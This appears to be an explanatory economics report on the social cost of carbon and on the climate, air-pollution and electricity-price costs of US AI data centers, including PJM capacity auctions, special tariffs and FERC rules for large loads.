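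An example from Resources for the Future shows what is at stake. A state agency is choosing new heating equipment for a building, and all three options heat it equally well. Option A costs $400 and emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide. Option B costs $500 and emits 1 ton. Option C costs $800 and emits nothing. The table adds the carbon cost at seven different values:

| Value of a ton | Option A | Option B | Option C | Cheapest |
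|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, carbon left out | $400 | $500 | $800 | A |
| $7, US damage only (2018 dollars) | $414 | $507 | $800 | A |
| $30, permit price (2025 dollars) | $460 | $530 | $800 | A |
| $51, interim value of 2021 (2020 dollars) | $502 | $551 | $800 | A |
| $190, EPA at 2 percent (2020 dollars) | $780 | $690 | $800 | B |
| $310, British target-based value (2020 dollars) | $1,020 | $810 | $800 | C |
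| $340, EPA at 1.5 percent (2020 dollars) | $1,080 | $840 | $800 | C |

Option A is cheapest when a ton is valued at less than $100, Option B between $100 and $300, and Option C above $300. An agency therefore only needs to know which of these ranges the SCC falls in. The dollar year can affect the choice when the SCC is close to a threshold. If the equipment prices are in 2026 dollars, the agency should use an SCC of $240 instead of $190, and B is still cheapest, at $740.

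### Objections to the SCC

Critics mainly complain that analysts can get almost any answer they like by changing the assumptions. Kevin Dayaratna, a statistician at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, tested this with colleagues by rerunning the federal models. In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Dayaratna (2025) reports that a 7 percent discount rate can cut the Obama-era estimates by 70 percent or more, a shorter time horizon by up to 20 percent, and a less sensitive climate by up to 70 percent. With generous assumptions about crops, the social cost of carbon can even turn negative, which would make emissions a net benefit. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favors natural gas and nuclear power, concludes in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that governments should keep the number out of energy decisions.

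Estimates of the cost of a ton of carbon do depend on their assumptions, and the EPA's own values nearly triple from its highest discount rate to its lowest. But a high or low estimate is only as credible as the assumption behind it, and some of the critics' assumptions are weak.

Supporters of a 7 percent discount rate point out that the federal budget office used that figure as its estimate of what private investment earns. Dayaratna reasons that money spent on cutting emissions could earn more elsewhere and leave future people better off. That is true only if someone invests the money for a century and pays the proceeds to the people harmed by climate change, and no institution does this. The models also express damage as lost consumption, so the discount rate should match the rate at which people trade consumption today for consumption later, which is near 2 percent based on bond yields.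 Dayaratna says the Obama administration ignored the budget office's advice, but that office helped lead the working group, and it said in 2015 that 7 percent was not appropriate for costs that fall on later generations.

Both critics doubt that anybody can foresee the world of 2300. The National Center for Energy Analytics compares the task to predicting today's technology in 1725. It also wrongly attributes much of the 2023 jump to a longer horizon. The working group had already run its models to 2300 in 2010. The horizon also matters less than the critics suggest. Dayaratna found that stopping after 150 years cuts the estimate by at most 20 percent, and in the EPA's newer models, discounted damages peak before 2100. Uncertainty about the twenty-third century is a good reason to publish a range, but stopping the calculation early means assuming no damage after the cutoff.

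The lower figures for warming come from estimates that Dayaratna considers closer to observed temperatures. The EPA's 10,000 runs already include both low and high values for warming, because FaIR reproduces the range in the latest assessment by the United Nations' climate panel. Using only the low end would require a reason to reject the rest of the evidence.

The critics have a stronger case on crops. Carbon dioxide helps plants grow, and the EPA's damage estimates include that benefit, though the critics suggest that official analyses neglect it. The National Center for Energy Analytics also cites research that restored missing data to the crop studies behind the RFF model and found almost no loss of yields. If that is right, the RFF model's damage estimate would fall by nearly half. The average of the three damage estimates would fall by much less, from about $230 to $196 for a ton emitted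 in 2030 (2020 dollars, 2 percent discount rate), because the Climate Impact Lab already puts crop damage at only $4. For the SCC to be negative, gains in farming would also have to outweigh the damage from all heat deaths.

The National Center for Energy Analytics asks why people today should make sacrifices for descendants who will be far richer. It cites a model in which consumption per person is 4.6 times as high in 2100 as in 2020. The Ramsey rule already allows for this. With the EPA's elasticity of 1.24, an extra dollar for someone that much richer counts as about 15 cents, before any pure time preference. The harder problem is that the EPA bases its discounting on the world's average growth, although much of the harm may fall on people who will still be poor. Germany's official estimate gives extra weight to losses in poorer countries. Resources, RFF's magazine, noted that this is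 one reason the German estimate was several times Canada's when GAO compared them.

#### Who pays and who gains

Americans pay for American emission cuts, while most of the benefit goes to people abroad. The National Center for Energy Analytics calls this "all pain and no gain," arguing that growing emissions in China and India will far exceed any US reductions. But a ton emitted in the US still does harm, whatever other countries emit. The social cost of carbon (SCC) measures the damage from one more ton, and the EPA finds that this damage increases as the climate warms.

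Whether the United States should count damage abroad is disputed. The country produces only about 12 percent of the world's emissions, so if every government counted only the harm to its own people, about 88 percent of the climate damage Americans suffer would go uncounted. The EPA wants US agencies to use the worldwide figure partly to encourage other governments to do the same, and cites a study in which one country's carbon pricing made others more likely to adopt it. The economist Matthew Kotchen has estimated that, purely out of self-interest, the United States should want every country to use a value equal to nearly 75 percent of the worldwide SCC.

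That reasoning depends on other governments responding. A government that expected no response and cared only about its own citizens would have a case for counting only domestic harm. But the $7 value would still be too low, because it left out harm that reaches Americans from abroad. For example, when floods in Thailand stopped factories that made computer parts in 2011, the American disk drive company Western Digital lost $199 million.

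#### Whether an uncertain number is better than none

Even if every assumption is defensible, the SCC may still be too unreliable to base major policy on. David Kreutzer, in 2021 comments for the Institute for Energy Research, an energy think tank, wrote that the models are mathematically sophisticated but not robust enough to justify regulating so much of the economy. EPRI (2021), an electricity research institute, criticized the government's process. Agencies had put new values in final rules without allowing comment on them, and the estimates had never had the kind of formal scientific review EPRI wanted. The EPA later took public comments and had seven outside experts review its 2023 method, and their reviews were largely favorable. This answered part of EPRI's complaint, but successive administrations have still changed the value.

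An agency that leaves the number out because it is uncertain is in effect using a value of zero, which few of the models support. It can instead check whether its choice changes across the plausible range. In the heating example, B is best at $120 and at $190, and C is best at $340, but A is best only if a ton does less than $100 of damage. Errors in the SCC matter more when it directly sets a payment, such as a tax or a subsidy, because every dollar of error then changes the amount paid.

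The EPA thinks its estimate of the social cost of carbon (SCC) is too low. The estimate leaves out most damage from storms, wildfires, floods and drought, as well as the loss of species, ocean acidification, migration and conflict. Researchers have estimated the effects of a few of these omissions. In one study, including eight climate tipping points, such as thawing permafrost that releases more carbon, raised the average SCC by about 25 percent. In another, updating how the FUND model values lost species raised that model's SCC by about 20 percent.

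Some omissions make the estimates too high rather than too low. The National Center for Energy Analytics points out that the models allow for lower death rates as incomes rise, but not for new medicines and other inventions that could protect people from heat. Deaths are the largest item in the damage. If such advances halved the health damage in the Climate Impact Lab's estimate, they would take about $90 off its $233 for a ton emitted in 2030, more than the roughly $57 that the tipping points would add. The list of missing harms is much longer than the list of missing benefits, but most items on both still have no dollar figure.

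## What the damage from data centers adds up to

The power plants that supply data centers damage the climate and pollute the air. Analysts value the climate damage with the social cost of carbon (SCC). In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026), Carnegie Mellon economist Nicholas Muller estimated that the climate and air pollution damage from nearly every US data center totaled $24.6 billion in 2025. Muller calls this total gross external damages because it doesn't subtract what companies pay to clean up pollution or buy emissions permits.

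### How Muller reached $24.6 billion

Muller took the power capacity of about 2,800 operating data centers from a commercial database and assumed a load factor of 55 percent. By this estimate, the sites used about 250 terawatt-hours, or 5 to 6 percent of US electricity. About 50 terawatt-hours went to 121 cryptocurrency mines, which many other counts leave out. The remaining 200 are close to the 192 terawatt-hours that *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated for 2024 without cryptocurrency.

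Each site is then assigned the average emission rate of its regional grid. For carbon dioxide, the last step is to multiply the tons by a social cost of carbon of about $190 per ton. The resulting $20.0 billion implies about 105 million tons, or 0.42 tons per megawatt-hour. That rate is higher than the US average of 0.37 tons, at which the climate damage would be about $17.6 billion.

Air pollution takes more steps, because the harm depends on who breathes it. Muller used AP4, a model that estimates how much each power plant's emissions raise the level of fine particles in every US county. The model then calculates extra deaths for each age group:

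extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − 1/e^(β × added particles))

Here β measures how strongly the risk of death rises with exposure, and Muller's central value comes from a long-running study of American adults. In a county of a million people, where 1 percent die in a normal year, data centers might add 0.01 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air. With a β of 0.006, that would cause about 0.6 extra deaths a year. No one in the county would notice so small a change, but similar changes across many large cities add up to billions of dollars in damage.

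Muller converts deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate the figure from surveys and from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. Muller applies the same value to everyone, whatever their age or income. Valuing the years of life lost instead would give a lower total, because fine particles mostly kill older people.

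Muller varied the main assumptions one at a time. In the table, the row for an SCC of zero shows the central case without the climate damage.

| Case | Climate damage | Air pollution damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case, SCC of $190 | $20.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $24.6 billion |
| SCC of $50 | $5.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| SCC of zero | $0 | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
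| Sites run at 75 percent of capacity | $27.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Fine particles are deadlier | $20.0 billion | $10.7 billion | $30.7 billion |

Climate damage makes up about 80 percent of the total at a social cost of carbon of $190 and about half at $50. Even if carbon is valued at zero, the remaining damage is $4.6 billion a year, nearly all of it to people living now in the United States.

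Texas and Virginia account for 30 percent of the damage, mainly because they have so many data centers. Damage per megawatt-hour averages about $100 nationally. Among the ten states with the most damage, it ranges from $66 in Oregon to $152 in Iowa. The average US business pays about $134 for a megawatt-hour, so including the damage would raise the price by roughly three quarters. In six of those ten states, the damage exceeds the price.

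Muller also compared the damage with the output of the data processing and hosting industry. Nationally, the damage equals about 5 percent of output, but in North Dakota it is $665 million and the industry's output is only $121 million. California produces 37 percent of the industry's output with 2 percent of the damage. The state figures count damage where the data center stands, although most of the harm happens elsewhere. Building every site that developers had planned by late 2025 would add another $20.8 billion in damage a year, a third of it from Virginia.

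### One gigawatt for a year

The same method works for a single site. An AI data center that draws one gigawatt continuously, cooling included, would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. At 0.367 tons per megawatt-hour, close to the US average, that would cause about 3.2 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. The climate damage would be about $610 million a year at an SCC of $190 per ton and $160 million at $50.

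Air pollution adds about $160 million if the site's power is as harmful as the average in Muller's study. The total is then $770 million or $320 million, depending on the SCC. The higher total is nearly as large as the site's yearly power bill of about $880 million, but less than 2 percent of the $40 billion to $50 billion it would cost to build and equip the site.

### Other estimates of the health costs

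Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated only the health costs of US data centers and got a higher figure than Muller. Using COBRA, a simplified EPA model for quick estimates, they estimated $6.7 billion in costs and about 430 deaths for 2023. For 2028, they estimated $11.7 billion if data centers grow slowly and $20.9 billion if they grow fast, with about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms in the fast case. The fast-case cost would still be only about 3.5 percent of the health cost of all the fuel that US power plants, factories and buildings burn.

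The 2023 figure is about $38 per megawatt-hour, roughly twice Muller's $18. COBRA counts illness as well as deaths, and its emissions data reflect the rules in force in 2018, so the power plants it models may be dirtier than today's. But the assumed deadliness of fine particles can account for the whole gap, since using Muller's higher value for it raises the damage to about $43.

The average American household bore about $47 of this cost in 2023, and households in the worst-hit county bore about seven times as much. Several of the worst-hit counties are in West Virginia, partly because coal plants there supply data centers in neighboring Virginia.

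Han and colleagues also counted pollution from the diesel generators that data centers keep for power cuts. If Virginia's generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, they cause $220 million to $300 million of harm a year. A long regional blackout could push emissions to the permitted limit and raise the harm tenfold.

Some AI sites now make their own electricity all year round. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2, a data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Satellites measured about 50% more nitrogen dioxide above the site in April to July 2026 than in the same months of the previous two years. No other urban area among the 656 they compared had such an unusual increase. The researchers estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 deaths a year, which they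 value at $49 million.

Nearly all of that harm comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a device that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Each gigawatt of such turbines causes about $38 million of damage a year at this site. That figure is lower than the $160 million for average grid power partly because it counts only particles formed from nitrogen oxides. When the researchers also counted sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, they found that the turbines did about as much harm per megawatt-hour as extra power from the regional grid, where coal plants do most of the damage.

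### Comparing the damage with AI's gains

Muller attributed $3.7 billion of this damage to AI, assuming that AI uses 15 percent of data centers' electricity. That equals 2.4 percent of the gain if AI raises US GDP by 0.5 percent, and 12 percent if AI raises it by 0.1 percent.

The 15 percent share is probably too low now, since the IEA's growth figures allow a share of up to about two fifths worldwide. Two fifths of Muller's damage estimate, excluding cryptocurrency mines, would be about $7.8 billion, or 5 percent of a 0.5 percent rise in GDP. If the social cost of carbon were also $340, the damage would be about 8 percent of that rise.

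International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for the whole world in *Power Hungry*. They used a model of 25 regions and 36 industries in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. They represented the AI boom as a rise in the information technology industry's productivity, just large enough to make data centers' power demand grow as fast as forecasters expected, which was 22 percent a year in the United States, 13 percent in Europe and 10 percent in China until 2030.

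Researchers compared a world without the data center boom to two versions of the boom, one under current energy policies and one in which governments guarantee prices for wind and solar power. Under current policies, the boom raises US electricity prices by 0.9 percent by 2030. If wind and solar grow no faster than in the past five years and nobody invests more in the grid, the increase is 8.6 percent, with the lack of grid investment contributing more than the limited growth of wind and solar.

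Under current policies, the AI boom adds 1.7 billion tons of greenhouse gases worldwide between 2025 and 2030, or 1.3 billion with the price guarantees. Bogmans and colleagues valued the damage at $39 per ton, for a total of $51 billion to $66 billion, or 1.3 to 1.7 percent of what AI adds to world GDP.

The $39 figure is the median of more than 1,800 published estimates of the SCC. Many economists and scientists consider it far too low, according to Axios in *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025). Frances Moore and colleagues, whose review supplied the median, also concluded that the evidence supports a high SCC. At $190 a ton, the cost rises to between $247 billion and $323 billion, or about 6 to 8 percent of the gain.

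### Does "small relative to the gains" settle the matter?

The total damage would exceed AI's total gains only if Muller's damage estimate were many times too low or the gains were close to zero. Using the higher estimate of AI's share, AI would need to add only about $8 billion a year to the US economy, beyond its own costs, to outweigh the damage.

The damage looks smaller as a percentage of the GDP that AI helps produce than as a percentage of AI's gain beyond its own costs, because GDP doesn't subtract what the chips and buildings could have earned in other uses. But GDP also leaves out the benefits people get from AI for free, which makes the damage look larger.

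Both studies also assume the gains. Muller picked a range of possible GDP increases, and in the IMF model data centers grow because AI makes the economy more productive. Neither calculation can show what happens if companies build the data centers and productivity doesn't rise. Bove wrote in *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (April 2026) that AI had yet to deliver the promised transformation, while the IEA saw early signs of higher productivity in some industries. Large gains look more likely than not given how fast AI is improving, but a company that invests in expectation of them keeps much of the profit if it is right, while other people bear the pollution either way.

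The people harmed by data centers are often not the ones who gain. Around Southaven, Mississippi, about 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Three quarters of them are Black, more than a quarter are poor, and two thirds live across the state line in Tennessee, whose regulators had no say over the turbines. Over 80 percent of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines. The climate damage falls largely on people who aren't born yet. If the gains exceed the damage, the winners could compensate everyone harmed and still come out ahead, but nothing requires them to. The IMF economists expect the gains to be unequal both between and within countries.

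#### Average emission rates

Muller uses average emissions, not the marginal emissions that a new site adds. Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang (2026) found in *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers* that existing gas plants would supply most of the extra power. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) adds that coal plants supply some.

This may matter little for the national total, because Muller's average of 0.42 tons per megawatt-hour is close to the 0.4 tons of a typical gas plant, and gas causes less deadly air pollution than coal. It matters more for choosing sites. In Muller's figures, climate damage is about $58 per megawatt-hour in Oregon and $111 in Iowa. If gas plants supplied the extra power in both states, it would be about $76 in each, and Oregon would lose its advantage. If a data center instead kept an old coal plant open, that plant's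 climate damage would be around $190 per megawatt-hour, wherever it was.

#### The last ton

A large total benefit from AI is also little evidence that any particular ton of emissions was worth it. IMF staff made this point in *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging*, calling the climate impact a concern "irrespective of" the social and economic benefits. Most real decisions are about which power plant to build, where to put the servers and whether to clean the exhaust, rather than whether to have AI at all. If a company can avoid a ton for $60 and that ton would do $190 of harm, avoiding it leaves society $130 better off, even if AI is worth trillions.

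Some of this harm looks cheap to avoid. Han and colleagues simulated moving work among one technology company's 13 US data centers, toward the sites where electricity did the least damage to health. This cut the health cost by 26 percent and the power bill by 2 percent. But the simulation let each site use up to 50 percent more power than normal, and few companies have that much spare capacity during a shortage.

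Other methods are less clearly worth the cost. The price guarantees in the IMF study avoid 0.4 billion tons of emissions, a benefit of about $16 billion at $39 a ton or $76 billion at $190. They cost governments 0.3 to 0.6 percent of GDP. Much of that money moves from taxpayers to power producers and their customers, so the cost to society is smaller, but it could still exceed the benefit.

Qiang and colleagues calculate that fitting catalytic controls to new gas turbines avoids about $1.50 to $1.60 of health damage for every dollar spent over 30 years. Over the one or two years that a "temporary" turbine may stay at one site, the controls avoid much less damage than they cost. If the state counts only the deaths within its own borders, each dollar avoids less than 30 cents of damage, even over the full 30 years.

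## What AI's demand costs the electricity system and its other customers

A data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, because it adds to the utility's costs but also helps pay them. US regulators usually set a utility's rates by adding up its yearly costs, including an allowed profit on what it has built, and dividing the total among its customers.

### When a new customer raises everyone's rates

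Suppose a utility spends $1,000 million a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so it charges an average of $100 per megawatt-hour. A new data center adds 2 terawatt-hours of annual demand. If the utility has spare plants and lines, it might spend only $100 million more, mostly on fuel. The average rate would fall to about $92, because $1,100 million would be spread over 12 terawatt-hours. If the utility has to build plants or lines and its costs rise by $400 million, the average rate would rise to about $117.

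Other customers break even if serving the data center costs $200 million, which is what the data center would pay for its electricity at the old rate. If serving it costs $400 million, the data center pays $233 million at the new average rate, and other customers pay the remaining $167 million. A regulator could prevent this by charging the data center the full $400 million, or $200 per megawatt-hour. AI companies could afford that because electricity is a small part of what a data center costs them.

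### Where the extra costs come from

More demand makes a grid run its expensive plants for more hours, which raises the market price of electricity for everyone, as in the International Monetary Fund's projections. When existing plants can't meet demand, the grid needs new ones. Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Center Power Play*, a Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) study, that new gas plants have become much more expensive over the past five years and that turbine shortages delay some by up to seven years.

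Data centers also need transmission lines and substations, and utilities often spread the cost over all their customers. Mike Jacobs, also of UCS, estimated in 2025 that a gap in the rules had left customers on the PJM grid, the largest in the US, with more than $4 billion of these connection costs.

Keeping an old coal plant open is faster than building a new plant, but old plants are expensive to run. In May 2025, just before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US Department of Energy ordered it to keep operating. The owner reported a net cost of $29 million for the first five weeks, which customers across much of the Midwest share. The department cited a shortage of reserves, not data centers in particular. However, Clemmer and colleagues cite a review of 75 utilities' plans in which many gave data center growth as a reason to delay coal retirements or build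 gas plants.

Other customers' rates may also rise if AI demand falls short of what the utility built for. If $300 million of the $400 million in the example pays for plants and lines, and the data center never opens, the utility has $1,300 million of costs and only its original 10 terawatt-hours of sales, so the rate rises to $130 per megawatt-hour. Developers often propose the same project to several utilities, which makes demand look larger than it is. Utilities also have little reason to be skeptical, since they earn a return on what they build.

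### Capacity prices in the PJM region

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and for capacity, a commitment to be available when the grid needs them most. It forecasts the highest demand, adds a reserve, and buys that much capacity at auction, normally three years ahead. Every seller gets the same price, so if higher forecast demand raises that price, customers pay more for all the capacity, not just the extra.

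In the auction for the year from June 2024, the price was $28.92 per megawatt-day. It has been at least nine times as high ever since. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's market, estimates how much lower the total would have been without existing and forecast data centers:

| Year starting June | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
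| 2026 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The prices come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's market monitor, attributed 38 percent of the latest auction's costs to data centers, and 46 percent, or $29.4 billion, of the costs of all four auctions. If customers paid the whole $6.3 billion, each resident's share would be about $94. Households pay less because businesses pay a large part and some utilities own their plants or have long-term contracts.

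Capacity is only one part of the cost of electricity. Data centers accounted for 9 percent of all PJM wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Total wholesale costs had risen 46 percent in a year, to $56.7 billion.

The latest auction, in July 2026, would have produced a higher price without the cap that PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators. Even at the capped price, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires (PJM, 2026). The standard allows for one shortage in ten years, so missing it raises the risk of blackouts. Only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought came from new plants or upgrades. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, but so far the money has mostly gone to existing ones. New Jersey's investigators say investors are reluctant to build because they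 are uncertain about data center growth and PJM's own rules.

Much of the cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for unbuilt data centers, according to Utility Dive. Some of them may never open. In autumn 2026, utilities in the region lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies concluded that PJM's planned special purchase of extra capacity might shrink from about 6,800 megawatts to 630 (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast, warning that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

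In *Full of Cold Air*, a SemiAnalysis report, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame most of the roughly 20 percent rise in residents' bills on the auction's design and PJM's model of the grid, rather than on data centers. They rebuilt the model and estimate that its errors will cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells data on AI and its power supply, so it has a stake in the question. But the two explanations can both be true, since data centers increased demand and the auction rules turned a modest shortage into a very large payment. Better rules could lower the cost without reducing the number of data centers, though the region would still need power plants to meet the demand.

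### Evidence that growth has lowered rates

Across the country, the recent record looks more like the $92 case. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared states' retail electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 and found that, after inflation, prices tended to fall in the states where electricity use grew fastest and to rise where it shrank. They attribute this to fixed costs, since a state with growing sales spreads the cost of its existing poles, wires and plants more widely. In a 2025 study that Amazon paid for, the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics similarly found that Amazon's data centers covered the costs of serving them.

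These results are good evidence that demand growth needn't raise rates, but weaker evidence about the next few years. Most of the period studied came before the turbine shortage and the jump in PJM's prices, when many utilities still had spare capacity. The average retail price can also fall without any household's rate changing, because large customers pay less per megawatt-hour than households do. For example, a data center that pays $70 per megawatt-hour lowers the average in a state where it is $120.

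PJM is closer to the $117 case because it is short of capacity. A utility elsewhere with idle plants may still be in the $92 case, but it can move to the $117 case as data centers use up its spare capacity.

### Special tariffs and minimum payments

Many states are creating separate rates, or tariffs, for very large customers. These usually include a minimum payment, which the customer owes even if it uses less electricity than it asked for. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission required large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for. The utility's list of proposed data centers then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13, so the tariff screened out less serious projects while adding little cost for the serious ones.

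Minimum payments protect other customers only partly, because a power plant lasts much longer than the contract. Virginia's regulators approved a tariff, starting in January 2027, for customers of 25 megawatts or more served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility. It requires 14-year contracts with minimum payments of 85 percent for transmission and distribution and 60 percent for generation. Suppose a plant built for a data center costs $300 million a year for 30 years, or $9 billion in all. The minimum payments for generation would guarantee about $2.5 billion over 14 years. If the data center left after that and nobody replaced it, other customers would owe the rest. Clemmer and colleagues also want utilities to require prepayments or letters of credit, which would help if a customer went bankrupt.

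A state's tariff also can't undo a regional price increase. Dominion can charge a data center for the substation that serves it, but when the same data center raises PJM's capacity price, customers in Ohio and New Jersey pay more too. Large technology companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from such increases. Bowring says they can't keep that pledge under PJM's current rules.

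### Data centers that bring their own power

Bowring proposes taking data centers out of the main auction. They would contract for their own generation, and PJM would run a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that can't. Other customers would then no longer pay for forecast data center demand, and developers of new plants could borrow against the long contracts.

For this to work, the generation has to be new. If a data center contracts for an existing nuclear plant's output, the grid has to replace that power, often with gas. Clemmer and colleagues therefore want states to forbid data centers from locating beside plants that already serve other customers. Federal regulators chose a milder rule for PJM. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid until the upgrades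 needed to keep the grid reliable are in service, and the plant's owner has to pay for them. The rule covers the cost of those upgrades but doesn't by itself add a new plant.

PJM has tried something between the two, the special purchase of new capacity whose target may now shrink. It would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, compared with $325 in the ordinary auction, according to the American Public Power Association. That could cost about $1.4 billion a year at the original target, or about $130 million at 630 megawatts. The main dispute has been over who pays. PJM's board warned that if states had no rules for charging new data centers, it was unclear which customers would pay, as Utility Dive reported. In September 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission, approved the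 plan only in part, over concerns about how it divided the costs, and froze it for five months. PJM filed a new version on October 29, with bidding to open on March 1, 2027, and results on May 10, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026).

### Cutting demand at peak hours

A grid needs enough plants and lines for its busiest hours, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. A data center that uses less power in those hours can therefore connect with less new construction. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US could add 76 gigawatts of new load to existing grids if those customers gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they could use in a year. A data center that halves its power when asked would have to do so for about 44 hours a year.

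This looks like a good deal for the grid and probably for the data center. If a one-gigawatt site can cut its demand by 500 megawatts at the peak, PJM needs to buy 500 megawatts less capacity, saving about $59 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day. Half the site represents about $22.5 billion of investment, which, spread over five years, comes to about $23 million for the 44 hours that half sits idle. The lost business could be worth more than that when computing power is scarce, but the operator also gains if flexibility gets the site connected a year earlier.

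Google is working with utilities in three states to shift AI training away from peak hours. Pausing training is easier than turning away users, so this may get harder as more computing power goes to running models for them. Shifting demand can also lower costs without lowering emissions. In *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (2025), Christopher Knittel and colleagues modeled three US regions and found that shifting demand cut costs in all of them. It helped wind and solar where they were plentiful, but where they were scarce it could keep coal and other steady plants running for longer.

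PJM also proposed being allowed to cut power during shortages to large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

### Federal rules on connecting large loads

That ruling reflects a division of authority that slows remedies. FERC controls the wholesale market and interstate lines, while states control retail sales, including what a data center pays its utility. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered each regional grid operator it regulates to justify or change its existing rules. The orders set no national tariff but spell out what FERC expects, according to the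 law firm Willkie's summary, *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026). Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

The operators filed their proposals in November. PJM wants to study requests from large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, to match new demand with new supply. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs more transparent, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A faster review would shorten the wait for a connection but wouldn't increase the supply of turbines, and FERC still has to approve the proposals.

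### How the supply mix changes costs and emissions

None of these remedies requires the new power to be clean. Clemmer and colleagues tested what difference that makes using ReEDS, a government model that finds the cheapest mix of US power plants under a given set of policies. They combined three policy cases with different rates of data center growth. The first case keeps current policies, under which wind and solar tax credits expire and power plants face no federal carbon limits. The second restores the tax credits. The third, a low-carbon case, adds carbon standards, more transmission and a target of cutting emissions 95 percent by 2050.

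Under current policies, data center growth makes US power plant emissions in 2035 19 percent higher, or 229 million metric tons, than they would be if data centers didn't grow. With faster growth, the increase is 29 percent, or 342 million tons. In the 19 percent case, emissions end up only 1 percent above their 2026 level, because without data center growth they would fall by about 15 percent.

More than 60 percent of the electricity for the new data centers comes from gas and coal in 2035. The table gives results for medium data center growth:

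| | Current policies | Tax credits restored | Low-carbon policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar output, 2026 to 2035 | +75% | +152% | +169% |
| Gas output, 2026 to 2035 | +23% | −16% | −13% |
| Coal output, 2026 to 2035 | −8% | −42% | −69% |
| Power plant CO₂, 2026 to 2035 | +1% | −33% | −48% |
| Wholesale cost to 2035, against current policies | | +$202 billion | +$291 billion |
| Wholesale cost to 2050, against current policies | | −$248 billion | +$412 billion |

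Clean power costs more in the first decade because builders pay for wind and solar farms up front and save on fuel later. Part of the saving from restored tax credits comes from moving costs from electricity bills to taxpayers. The low-carbon case costs 7 percent more than current policies through 2050. If the gap in emissions between the two widens steadily, the low-carbon case avoids roughly 18 billion tons by then, at about $23 a ton. Discounting could raise that figure, but it would have to be about eight times as high to reach the EPA's $190.

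Clemmer and colleagues estimate that added data center demand would cause $1.5 trillion in climate damage by 2035 under current policies. That looks too high, though the case for cleaner supply doesn't depend on it. Even if data centers caused the full 229 million tons of emissions every year from 2026 through 2035, the total would be about 2.3 billion tons. At $300 a ton, slightly more than the EPA's central value for 2030 in today's dollars, the damage would be about $690 billion.

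Clemmer and colleagues attribute $924 billion of wholesale electricity costs between 2026 and 2050 to data centers under current policies, about 16 percent of the total. Their figure of 18 percent compares data centers' costs with everyone else's. If data center demand grows quickly, the cost exceeds $1.6 trillion. The model calculates costs for the whole system rather than individual bills, and tariffs determine how much of the cost other customers pay.

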